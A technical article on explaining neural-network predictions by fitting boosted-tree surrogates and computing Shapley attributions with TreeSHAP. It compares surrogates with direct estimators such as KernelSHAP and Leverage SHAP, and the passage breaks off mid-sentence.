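# Explaining a neural network with a tree-ensemble surrogate and TreeSHAP

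## Background: Shapley values, boosted trees and surrogate models

An analyst can explain a neural network's predictions by training a second model, a tree-ensemble surrogate, to reproduce the network's outputs. The analyst then runs an algorithm called TreeSHAP on the surrogate's decision trees to find how much each input feature contributed to a given prediction. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features (is the temperature above 38 °C?) until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the output. This structure lets TreeSHAP compute the contributions exactly, which is infeasible for most networks. The contributions are exact for the trees, but they describe the network only as far as the trees imitate it well.

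### Attributions and the Shapley value

An attribution is the part of the difference between a model's prediction and a baseline that is assigned to one feature. Suppose a model scores a patient's disease risk at 80, while the average patient scores 20. The attributions divide the 60-point difference among the patient's features.

One could divide them in many ways. The Shapley value is a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1951 for games in which players earn something together and have to share it out. In machine learning the features take the place of the players. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features treated as present, with the rest treated as missing, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output for that coalition. With $M$ features in all, forming the set $N$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

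$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added, taken over all $M!$ orders in which the features can be added one at a time. In the formula, the fraction with the factorials is the share of those orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

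*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives a two-feature example. Its tree outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else, and the four combinations of symptoms are equally common in the data. The expected output is 20 when neither symptom is known. It rises to 40 if we know only that the patient has a fever, since half of feverish patients also cough, and the same is true if we know only about the cough. If we know the patient has both, it is 80. Considering fever first therefore gives it 20 points and cough 40, and considering cough first reverses the amounts. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature (20 + 40) / 2 = 30. When Lundberg and colleagues showed this tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points between the features, the most popular answer was an even split.

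What follows relies mainly on two properties of the Shapley value, efficiency and linearity. Efficiency means that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which here is 30 + 30 = 80 − 20. Linearity means that the Shapley values of a sum of two models are the sums of their Shapley values. A second tree in the same paper illustrates linearity. It adds 10 points to the first tree's output whenever the patient coughs, which raises the baseline to 25 and the prediction to 90. The extra term alone has an average of 5 and an output of 10, so cough gets 5 points and fever gets none. Adding these to the first tree's values gives 30 for fever and 35 for cough, which sum to 65 = 90 − 25, as efficiency requires.

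The Saabas method, an older heuristic for trees, gets this wrong. It follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature tested at that point. The second tree tests cough first, so cough receives 25 and fever 40, even though cough has the larger effect on the output. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues give the general result in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency and consistency and gives zero to features that have no effect. Consistency means that a feature's attribution never falls when the model comes to depend on it more.

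Linearity matters for surrogates in a more direct way too. Write the network as $f$ and the surrogate as $g$. Then $f = g + (f - g)$, and so

$$\phi_i(f) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(f - g)$$

The last term is the Shapley value of the residual, which is the network's output minus the surrogate's output on the same input or coalition. An explanation computed from the trees alone omits this term. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) use this identity to estimate the missing term from samples and add it back.

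Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the sum runs over every coalition of features, and 100 features form about 10<sup>30</sup> coalitions. For a neural network, practitioners normally estimate the values directly with a method such as KernelSHAP, which runs the network on a sample of coalitions.

### What a missing feature means

A network needs a number for every input, so to compute the value function for a subset of features, we have to choose values for the missing ones.

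The interventional value function fills them from background data, a set of reference rows $B$. For each background row $b$ it forms a hybrid input, which takes the features in $S$ from the explained case $x$ and the other features from $b$. It then averages the model's outputs over the rows:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} f(x_S,\, b_{N \setminus S})$$

With no features present, every hybrid is a background row, so the baseline is the model's average output on the background data. With all features present, every hybrid is $x$.

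Because of linearity, one can also compute the Shapley values against one background row at a time and average afterwards. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) contains a proof. For the first fever-and-cough tree the calculation looks like this:

| Background row | Baseline | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fever, no cough | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Fever, no cough | 0 | 0 | 80 |
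| No fever, cough | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Fever and cough | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 30 |

When the explained patient is compared with a background patient who also has a fever, the explained patient's fever makes no difference and cough receives all the credit. Averaging the background data into one row saves work, but according to *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), it is safe only for linear models.

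The table also shows that the attributions depend on the choice of rows. A doctor who compares the patient only with people who have neither symptom attributes 40 to each symptom, from a baseline of 0. A doctor who compares the patient with everyone attributes 30 to each, from a baseline of 20. This difference is not an estimation error. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that different background distributions define different target values, so two attributions are comparable only if they use the same background data.

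Hybrid inputs can combine feature values that do not occur together, such as a three-year-old's age and an adult's weight of 80 kg. Filling in features this way breaks their dependence on one another, and *RelShap* (2026) warns that the completed input may then lie off the data manifold, the region where real inputs occur. Conditional Shapley values try to avoid this by drawing the missing features from their distribution given the present ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, nonetheless defend the interventional choice. They use the causal distinction between observing a value and setting it to argue that the unconditional distribution is the right one for a dropped feature. The interventional choice is also practical for surrogate work, because the network and the trees can be compared on the same hybrid inputs. TreeSHAP supports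 both the interventional value function and a path-dependent one, which averages over missing features using training counts stored in the tree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two disagree when features are correlated.

### How gradient boosting builds a model

A single small tree is a crude model, since it can output only as many different numbers as it has leaves. Gradient boosting adds up many of them. It starts from a constant, usually the average of the target, and computes how far this falls short of the target on every training row. It fits a small tree to those shortfalls, adds a fraction $\eta$ of the tree's output to the running sum, recomputes the shortfalls and repeats:

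$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, h_m(x)$$

Here $h_m$ is the $m$-th tree. If a row's target is 0.80 and the average is 0.30, the shortfall is 0.50. If the first tree puts the row in a leaf with the value 0.40 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the sum rises to 0.34, leaving a shortfall of 0.46 for the next tree. The finished model is a constant plus a weighted sum of trees, so by linearity its Shapley values are the weighted sums of the trees' Shapley values. XGBoost and LightGBM are two widely used libraries for training boosted trees. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, trained an XGBoost model of 300 trees, each at most six tests deep and with $\eta$ = 0.01, to predict a cognitive score from 200 gene-expression features.

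### Two places to fit the trees

A surrogate is trained to predict the output of another model, rather than something observed in the world, such as whether a patient survived. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth, so a surrogate that reproduces the network's outputs exactly, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity.

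An analyst can fit the trees to the network in either of two places. An input surrogate learns from pairs of inputs and network outputs across a dataset. For an imaginary network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from three features, the training rows might be:

| Age | Temperature (°C) | Cough | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 36.8 | no | 0.06 |
| 52 | 37.1 | yes | 0.22 |
| 71 | 38.9 | yes | 0.81 |

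Each row requires one query to the network, and the fitted trees can then be used to explain predictions for any number of patients. The analyst chooses the background data later, when running TreeSHAP. *ShapShift* (2026), a recent example, trains a single tree instead of an ensemble on a neural network's predictions and uses Shapley values to explain why the average prediction differs between two datasets.

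A coalition surrogate concerns one explained input only. Its training rows are pairs of coalitions and the network's output on each, so the columns no longer hold ages and temperatures. They record whether each feature is present. For the 71-year-old patient they might be:

| Age present | Temperature present | Cough present | Network's output on the masked patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
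| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

With the interventional value function, each number in the last column is an average over hybrid inputs, so one row may require many queries to the network. The trees here learn the value function $v$, not the network $f$. The training data already depends on how "missing" was defined, so changing the background rows means recomputing the data and retraining the trees.

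This patient doesn't need a surrogate, because three features have only eight coalitions. With thirty features there are more than a billion, so the trees have to estimate the values of coalitions that the analyst did not evaluate. TreeSHAP explains the row of all ones against a single background row of all zeros. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) uses this set-up, although its players are the people who contributed training data to an image generator. According to the paper, the values are exact given the fitted trees, and the remaining error depends on how well the trees generalise over the $2^n$ possible coalitions of $n$ players.

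Much of the recent work takes this second form. *ProxySPEX* (2025) masks parts of an input to a large language model, records the model's output for each mask and fits boosted trees to the results. Witter and colleagues also fit trees to coalition values, then correct for the residual. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) extends the approach to the joint effects of several features.

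### Where the method came from

Input surrogates are the older idea. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a single decision tree to imitate a network. Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data near the leaves because each test divides the training set further. TREPAN therefore generates new inputs and labels them with the network, so that it has at least 1,000 examples for choosing each test. It draws each feature's value from that feature's own distribution, within the limits set by tests higher up the tree, so the generated inputs can be as odd as hybrid inputs. To improve fidelity, it next expands the node where the share of inputs arriving, multiplied by the tree's estimated rate of disagreement with the network, is largest.

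On four datasets, with trees of at most 15 tests, TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test cases. Agreement was lowest for recognising promoters in DNA, even though the tree classified 87.6% of cases correctly and the network 90.6%. Fidelity therefore needs to be measured separately from accuracy. Agreement on the class is also a lenient test, since a network and a tree can predict the same class with very different probabilities.

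Craven and Shavlik kept their tree small so that a person could read it. Boosted trees are harder to read but fit more closely. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015), in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, fitted gradient-boosted trees to the soft outputs of deep networks (predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels), using the records of 398 patients. They judged the trees' accuracy by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients who had the outcome above those who did not, but this does not show how faithfully the trees copied the network. A follow-up by Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction*, applied the approach to children with acute lung injury and reported that it predicted death and days off the ventilator better than existing methods.

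A boosted model can have hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to read, and the usual summaries of such models were unreliable. Lundberg and Lee showed that gain, the total reduction in error from a feature's splits, can fall when the model comes to rely on that feature more. Their preprint introduced TreeSHAP to address this. Calculating Shapley values directly takes time proportional to $TL2^M$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and $M$ features. TreeSHAP reduces this to $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree, so the time no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. By 2018 Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, over 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. Their 2020 version added exact interventional values, with background data chosen by the user. Explaining a whole dataset still sometimes took longer than training the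 trees, according to *GPUTreeShap* (2020), which moved the calculation to graphics processors.

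## Deciding between a tree surrogate and direct estimation

A direct estimate has sampling error, which the analyst can reduce by running more queries on the network. An input surrogate needs no queries once the trees are trained, but its attributions leave out the Shapley value of the residual, which more TreeSHAP computation can't recover. The choice depends largely on how many queries a direct estimate needs, which in turn depends on how the estimator works.

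Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP all treat the network as a black box. They require only that the analyst can run it on any hybrid input.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling uses a random sample of the $M!$ orders in which the features can be added. For each order, the analyst starts with every feature missing, adds the features one at a time by setting them to their values in the explained case, and credits each change in the output to the feature just added. Each feature's credits are then averaged over the sampled orders.

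*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) points out that one ordering of $M$ features gives an estimate for every feature with $M + 1$ evaluations of the value function, because the value after one feature is added is also the value before the next. With 30 features, 2,048 evaluations are enough for 66 orderings. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions would equal the true Shapley value. Its typical error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ orderings, so halving the error takes four times as many evaluations.

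Pairing each order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. For the 71-year-old pneumonia patient, the predicted probability was 0.81 with all features present and 0.19 with none. Adding temperature first raises the output from 0.19 to 0.35, which credits temperature with 0.16. In the reverse order, adding temperature last raises the output from 0.44 to 0.81, which credits it with 0.37. The average is 0.265. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if features interact only in pairs. If age, temperature and cough also have a joint three-way effect, 0.265 is an estimate that will change as more orders are included.

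### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the calculation into a regression. They fit an additive model to the coalition values, in which each present feature contributes a fixed amount:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{0<|S|<M} w(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

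The coefficients must sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which enforces efficiency. With these weights and every coalition included, the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

This holds even when the additive model fits badly. In the first fever-and-cough tree, the value function is 20 with neither symptom known, 40 with either one and 80 with both. The regression minimises $(\phi_{\text{fever}} - 20)^2 + (\phi_{\text{cough}} - 20)^2$ with the two coefficients summing to 60, which gives 30 each. The fitted model then predicts 50 for fever alone, where the true value is 40. The coefficients are still right, because the residual, the difference between the value function and the fitted model, has Shapley values of zero. Boosted trees have no such guarantee, so they have to fit well.

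Thirty features have too many coalitions to evaluate, so KernelSHAP works from a sample:

1. Evaluate the network with no features present and with all of them present.
2. Draw coalitions at random, with probability proportional to $w(S)$.
3. Compute $v(S)$ for each, averaging the network's output over the background rows.
4. Solve the least-squares problem on the sampled coalitions, keeping the constraint on the sum.

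Every coalition contributes to the estimate for every feature. Step 4 counts the sampled coalitions equally because step 2 has already applied the weights.

KernelSHAP is consistent (it converges to the true values as the sample grows), but for some years it was unclear whether it is also unbiased. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, could not prove it either way, so they ran the estimator 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset and found that nearly all of the error was variance. They also built a provably unbiased version, but its variance was much higher, so they recommended the original. Mayer and Wüthrich later showed that KernelSHAP is technically not unbiased, because a random sample can contain too few distinct coalitions to determine a unique solution, which leaves the estimate undefined. The bias in their small examples was negligible.

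They also proved that, for large samples, the error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it does for permutation sampling. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) gave the first guarantees for KernelSHAP at finite sample sizes. The number of queries these guarantees require grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error.

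Pairing helps here too. Whenever Covert and Lee draw a coalition, they also evaluate its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why this works so well in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Shapley values depend only on the differences $v(S) - v(S^c)$ between a coalition and its complement, not on the sums $v(S) + v(S^c)$. For example, temperature's 0.265 also equals ½ × [(0.81 − 0.19) − (0.44 − 0.35)]. Paired sampling makes the regression fit the differences separately from the sums, so the sums add no noise.

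Neither permutation sampling nor KernelSHAP is better in every respect. In a ten-feature example from Mayer and Wüthrich, one paired order in permutation sampling gave a more precise estimate than one pair of coalitions in KernelSHAP, but it took 20 evaluations instead of two, and KernelSHAP was more precise per evaluation. If a group of features does not interact with the rest, any single order in permutation sampling gives that group its correct total, while KernelSHAP can get it wrong.

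### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic, and they favour very small and very large coalitions. With 30 features, about 26% of the draws contain either one feature or 29, while only 1.7% contain 15. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) keep the regression but sample coalitions using leverage scores, a standard measure of how much one row of data can influence a regression. Computing these scores for $2^M$ rows would normally be infeasible, but here the score of a coalition $S$ is $1/\binom{M}{|S|}$.

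To sample by that score, the analyst draws a coalition size uniformly from 1 to $M-1$, then draws a random coalition of that size. With 30 features, each size gets 3.4% of the draws. Because these probabilities no longer match $w(S)$, the regression weights each sampled coalition by $w(S)$ divided by its probability of selection. The full algorithm also draws each coalition together with its complement and never evaluates the same coalition twice.

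Musco and Witter prove that on the order of $M \log M$ evaluations suffice to bring the regression's loss close to the minimum. Beyond that point, the bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so the bound on the error again falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bound is looser for networks whose value function is far from additive, and the measured errors were also larger in such cases. Witter and colleagues note that the method, like KernelSHAP, is consistent but biased.

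On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. At ten evaluations per feature, the mean squared error relative to the size of the attributions was 0.014 for Leverage SHAP and 0.023 for KernelSHAP on a dataset about communities, and 0.00025 and 0.0030 on one about California. These figures are weak evidence about networks, because the models explained were XGBoost ensembles, chosen so that TreeSHAP could compute the true values. Fumagalli and colleagues tested two networks with few enough inputs to compute exact values, the language model DistilBERT with 14 features and a vision transformer with 16. At roughly 100 evaluations per feature, the mean squared error of Leverage SHAP was about an eighth of permutation sampling's for DistilBERT and under a third for the vision transformer.

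I would not treat KernelSHAP as obsolete on this evidence.

Chen and colleagues show that its guarantee is at worst a logarithmic factor weaker than Leverage SHAP's, and much stronger for some models. No sampling scheme performed best in all of their experiments.

### Using the network's internals

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper as KernelSHAP, needs access to the network's layers. It computes Shapley values for small components, such as a single activation function, for which they are easy to compute. It divides each value by the difference between the component's input and its expected value, and passes the resulting multipliers backwards through the network to the features. Chaining the multipliers assumes that the features are independent and that the network behaves linearly between components. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate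 Shapley value feature attributions*, therefore class DeepSHAP as biased but free of variance. It is fast and gives the same answer every time, but more computation does not bring that answer closer to the true Shapley value. A tree surrogate is also biased, but fitting the trees better can reduce its bias.

### What the queries cost

With the interventional value function, evaluating one coalition means running the network once per background row. Suppose an analyst uses 2,048 coalitions and 100 background rows. One explanation takes 2,048 × 100 = 204,800 network evaluations, and 10,000 explanations take about 2 billion. An input surrogate trained on 50,000 labelled rows takes 50,000 evaluations in total, however many predictions it goes on to explain. How much this matters depends on the network's speed:

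| Network evaluations per second | One direct explanation | 10,000 direct explanations | Labelling 50,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 seconds | 34 minutes | 0.05 seconds |
| 10,000 | 20 seconds | 57 hours | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 5.7 hours | 6.5 years | 83 minutes |

Directly estimating $K$ explanations, each with $m$ coalitions and $|B|$ background rows, takes $K \cdot m \cdot |B|$ queries to the network. The surrogate uses fewer queries once this number exceeds the number of training rows. In this example, it uses fewer from the first explanation, because labelling the training set takes only a quarter as many queries as one direct explanation.

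This comparison somewhat overstates the surrogate's advantage, because a direct estimate can use far fewer queries. If the analyst compares the case with a single background row, the estimate takes 2,048 queries, and the break-even point moves to the 25th explanation. The analyst can also keep all 100 rows and draw one at random for each order in permutation sampling. By linearity the estimate is still unbiased, though noisier for the same number of orders. If a small background set must represent a large dataset, Chen and colleagues suggest in their survey choosing the rows by clustering, so that they cover the data better than a random sample of the same size.

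Besides labeling the training set, using a surrogate requires tuning the trees and measuring their fidelity, and a careful analyst will also compare some of the attributions with direct estimates. Direct estimates for 100 cases take about 20 million queries, which is 400 times as many as the training set takes but only 1% of the number needed to explain all 10,000 cases directly.

Coalition surrogates don't share this advantage because, like direct estimators, they need new queries for every new explanation. They are worth using only if the trees reach a given accuracy from fewer coalitions than a direct estimator needs, which Witter and colleagues found at larger query budgets but not at small ones.

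### When a surrogate is the better choice

The case for a tree surrogate is clearest when an analyst has logged predictions but no access to the network. A bank's auditor might hold 200,000 past applications with the scores that a vendor's network gave them. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP cannot run because they need the network's output on hybrid applications, which nobody submitted. The auditor can still train trees on the log. However, the log can't be used to check the trees' predictions on hybrid applications, and TreeSHAP's interventional values depend on those predictions.

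When the network can be queried, a surrogate is most useful if many explanations are needed or each query costs money. A hospital that wants an explanation beside every risk score, or a firm that pays a provider for each call, can use the network to label one training set and then compute explanations without querying it again. The same trade-off appears with conditional Shapley values. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, found that regression-based methods are often slow to train but then explain quickly, while Monte Carlo methods are the reverse.

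The data also has to suit trees. Tests on single features work when the columns are measurements such as age, temperature or income, and when there are few enough columns for 50,000 rows to show how they combine. A small colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 input values, and a test on one of them means little because shifting an object slightly changes which pixels it covers. Raw text doesn't have fixed columns, since the fifth word plays different roles in different sentences.

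### When to query the network directly

For a few explanations of a fast network, a surrogate saves seconds or minutes of computing but takes an analyst much longer than that to fit and check. A surrogate is also unlikely to improve on direct estimation when there are few features. Eleven features have 2,048 coalitions, so the budget above covers all of them and the result has no sampling error.

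High stakes in a single case also favor direct estimation. If a patient contests a decision, good average fidelity across a dataset is weak evidence that the trees match the network for that patient. A direct estimate concerns the patient's own case, and its uncertainty can be measured. Covert and Lee show how to estimate the remaining error while KernelSHAP runs and how to forecast the number of samples it still needs. The analyst can keep sampling until the uncertainty is too small to change which feature ranks first. With a surrogate, the analyst cannot rely on more queries to remove the error. Fumagalli and colleagues note that if the fitted model cannot represent the value function, its Shapley values may not converge to the true ones even with unlimited queries.

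For images and text, analysts usually group the raw input into patches or words and mask whole groups. Each group then counts as one feature, and the analyst can apply either a direct estimator or a coalition surrogate to the masks.

These conditions can conflict. An insurer with a million routine predictions and a few dozen disputed ones can reasonably explain the routine ones with a tree surrogate and the disputed ones with direct estimates, as long as both methods use the same background data.

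| Situation | Suggested method | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logged predictions, no access to the network | Input surrogate | Direct estimators need outputs on hybrid inputs |
| Thousands of explanations, tens of tabular features | Input surrogate, with direct estimates for a sample | One labelled dataset replaces billions of queries |
| Slow or expensive queries, tabular features | Input surrogate | No queries after training |
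| About 11 features or fewer, affordable queries | Direct calculation over all coalitions | No sampling error |
| A few explanations, fast network | Leverage SHAP or paired KernelSHAP | Little to gain from fitting trees |
| One contested, high-stakes case | Direct estimate, run until the uncertainty is small | The error is measurable for that case |
| Pixels or text | Direct estimate or coalition surrogate on patches or words | Raw inputs make poor columns for trees |

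## Fitting boosted trees to the network and measuring fidelity

An input surrogate is an ordinary boosted model trained to predict the network's output, so any gradient-boosting library can fit one, and the training rows don't need labels. The targets contain no noise, because a network with fixed weights normally returns the same output for the same row. Errors in the surrogate therefore come from the choice of target, the choice and number of training rows, and the tree settings.

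### What the trees should predict

A network that separates two classes usually computes a logit $z$, which can be any real number, and converts it to a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The analyst can fit the trees to the logit, to the probability or to the predicted class, which is 1 when $p$ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

Attributions are in the units of the target, so fitting the trees to logits and fitting them to probabilities can give quite different attributions. A symptom that adds 1 to the logit raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 for a patient who starts at a logit of 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 for one who starts at 3. If several symptoms each add a fixed amount to the logit, they interact on the probability scale, and the trees need more depth to reproduce those interactions. The drawback of fitting to logits is that squared error penalises predicting 7 for a logit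 of 6 as heavily as predicting 1 for a logit of 0, although the probabilities at 6 and 7 differ by less than 0.002.

A hospital that displays risks as percentages should fit the probabilities. Logits suit an analyst who wants to know how the network combines evidence, or who cares about the difference between a risk of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. It is better to decide before fitting, because converting each logit attribution with the formula for $p$ does not give attributions for the probability. If a log holds only probabilities, the analyst can recover the logits as $\log(p/(1-p))$, after limiting $p$ to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 so that a score rounded to 1 does not give an infinite logit.

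Class labels discard the differences that attributions measure. Burger (2026) notes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become the label 1. For the 71-year-old pneumonia patient, adding temperature first raised the output from 0.19 to 0.35, and adding it last raised the output from 0.44 to 0.81. If we replace those four outputs with labels, the first increase changes from 0.16 to 0 and the second from 0.37 to 1.

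This fault occurred in *A Robustness-Oriented Quantum–Classical Hybrid Machine Learning Pipeline for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Zorlu and Colak, 2026), which trained boosted trees on the class labels of a quantum classifier. The classifier is a simulated quantum circuit that estimates the probability of malignancy from eight features of cell nuclei. On 171 held-out cases, the trees agreed with the classifier's label 97.1% of the time, but the R² between their probabilities was only 0.269. R² here is roughly the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the trees reproduced. The correlation was 0.906, so a straight-line rescaling of the trees' probabilities would have raised R² to 0.906², or about 0.82. Most of the error was therefore in the scale, as expected from trees trained on zeros and ones. Zorlu and Colak treat the feature ranking as evidence of global agreement only,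 which seems right.

A worse fault is to train the second model on the original outcomes and call it a surrogate. In *Machine Learning Triage of LDLR Variants of Uncertain Significance*, Linga, Ibrahim and Al-Dewik (2026) built an XGBoost model to classify variants of a cholesterol-related gene as pathogenic or benign. A software incompatibility kept them from running TreeSHAP on it, so they computed SHAP values on a random forest instead. They trained the forest on the same data as the XGBoost model, not on that model's outputs. The two were about equally accurate (AUC 0.993 and 0.994), but such models can still rely on different features, especially when the features overlap. Linga and colleagues warn that the values describe the forest, and use them only to support a separate test in which they removed groups of features. Training the forest on the XGBoost model's probabilities would have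 taken no more work and would have let them measure the forest's fidelity to that model.

A model trained on true outcomes is useful for comparison with a surrogate. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained one transparent model on a black box's risk scores and another on the true outcomes, then used the differences between the two models to learn about the black box.

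### Which inputs to train on

Training on real rows fits the trees to the network where its actual inputs lie, but leaves them unconstrained elsewhere. If every feverish patient in the data also coughs and no one else does, a split on fever and a split on cough fit the network's outputs equally well, even if the network responds only to fever. The two splits give different predictions for patients with a fever and no cough, and interventional TreeSHAP evaluates the trees on hybrid inputs like these.

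Adding random noise to real rows fills some of the gaps, but it can produce impossible rows. Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical features in the Adult census dataset, and 72.9% of the generated records broke a physical constraint. Most of them had a negative capital gain or capital loss. When both amounts are zero, symmetric noise makes each one negative half of the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of those records. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%.

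Preserving correlations in the noise produced fewer implausible combinations of feature values. For the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei, which are almost perfectly correlated, 66.4% of the rows generated with independent noise were far from real ones, compared with 11.7% with correlated noise. For radius and texture, which are weakly correlated, the two kinds of noise gave nearly the same rate.

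Instead of adding noise, the analyst can train on hybrid inputs, generated as follows:

1. Draw one row from the cases to be explained and another from the background data.
2. Draw a coalition size uniformly from 0 to $M$, then a random coalition of that size.
3. Take the coalition's features from the explained row and the rest from the background row.
4. Run the network on the result and record its output.

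Any order of adding features passes through exactly one coalition of each size, so step 2 draws coalitions in the same proportions as the Shapley value uses them. With 30 features, only 2 draws in 31 give an intact row, so real rows should be added separately. An analyst with 50,000 queries might start with 25,000 real rows and 25,000 hybrids, then adjust the split after measuring fidelity on both. Hybrids also require the analyst to choose the background data before fitting. An analyst who isn't ready to choose can draw the second row from the whole dataset.

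The choice of training inputs can change an explanation while barely changing the fidelity score. For 250 people in the Adult data, Burger explained a random forest with LIME, which fits a linear model around one input. Burger trained the linear model on intact rows from near each person, and also on the same rows with every column shuffled, which broke the dependence between features. Shuffling changed the top-ranked feature for 20.4% of people, whereas drawing a new sample of intact rows changed it for 8.0%. Yet the linear model's mean squared disagreement with the forest on nearby held-out rows was almost the same, at 0.00656 with shuffling and 0.00642 without. These rankings come from linear coefficients rather than Shapley values of trees, but with either method, a good fidelity score on real rows does not establish which features drove the model's predictions.

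### Depth, number of trees and column sampling

A tree of depth $D$ tests at most $D$ features on the way to a leaf, so it can represent interactions among at most $D$ features. A sum of depth-one trees is a sum of single-feature effects, so it cannot reproduce the first fever-and-cough tree, which has depth two, however many trees it has.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity and its fidelity, because the surrogate is meant to be readable. With TreeSHAP nobody has to read the trees, so added complexity mainly increases computing time. A full tree of depth 6 has 64 leaves and one of depth 10 has 1,024. TreeSHAP's time grows with the number of leaves times the squared depth, so the deeper tree takes about 44 times as long to explain. It also needs far more training rows to fill its leaves.

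The number of trees needed depends on the learning rate $\eta$. Even if every tree matched the current shortfalls perfectly, a fraction $(1-\eta)^T$ of the original shortfall would remain after $T$ trees. This fraction is 4.9% after 300 trees with $\eta = 0.01$, and 0.5% after 50 trees with $\eta = 0.1$. Analysts usually add trees until the error on a validation set stops falling. With noise-free targets, the error may keep falling slowly for a long time, but the analyst can stop once the gains are too small to affect the explanation.

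More trees also help the ensemble approximate smooth functions. Each tree's output is a step function, so the ensemble needs many small steps to follow a network whose output rises gradually with age. Above the age of the oldest patient in the training data, the ensemble's output stays constant as age increases, even if the network's output keeps changing.

Library defaults can cause problems on small datasets. When Zorlu and Colak trained LightGBM directly on diagnoses using less than a fifth of their roughly 398 training cases, its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. They attribute this to default leaf-size limits combined with column sampling, which blocked every useful split and left the model with a constant output. The same limits apply when LightGBM is fitted to a network's output.

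Column sampling restricts each tree to a random subset of the features, which helps prevent overfitting. In a surrogate, it also affects how attribution is divided among correlated features. Given both weight and body-mass index, the trees may use whichever fits slightly better for nearly all splits. Column sampling forces some trees to use the other one, so the attributions become more even. This evenness is not evidence about the network, which may rely on only one of the two. Hybrid inputs provide better evidence because weight and body-mass index vary separately in them. I would therefore judge column sampling by its effect on held-out fidelity, including on hybrids.

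Held-out testing needs three sets of rows: one to fit the trees, one to choose the settings and one to measure fidelity at the end. The analyst should split the real rows before making any hybrids. Otherwise a test hybrid may share most of its values with a training hybrid, which would make the test too easy. The test rows should preferably be new to the network too, since networks often give more extreme outputs on their own training data.

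All of these settings aim at predicting the network's output accurately, which is not quite the same as explaining it well. *ShapShift* grows its surrogate trees for the explanation itself. It credits the change in a network's average prediction between two datasets $P$ and $Q$ to changes in the share of cases that take each branch of a tree. Anything that changes within a leaf remains unexplained. Ordinary tree growth can leave a lot unexplained, because it groups cases with similar predictions without regard to which dataset they come from. *ShapShift* instead chooses splits that minimise, over the leaves $l$,

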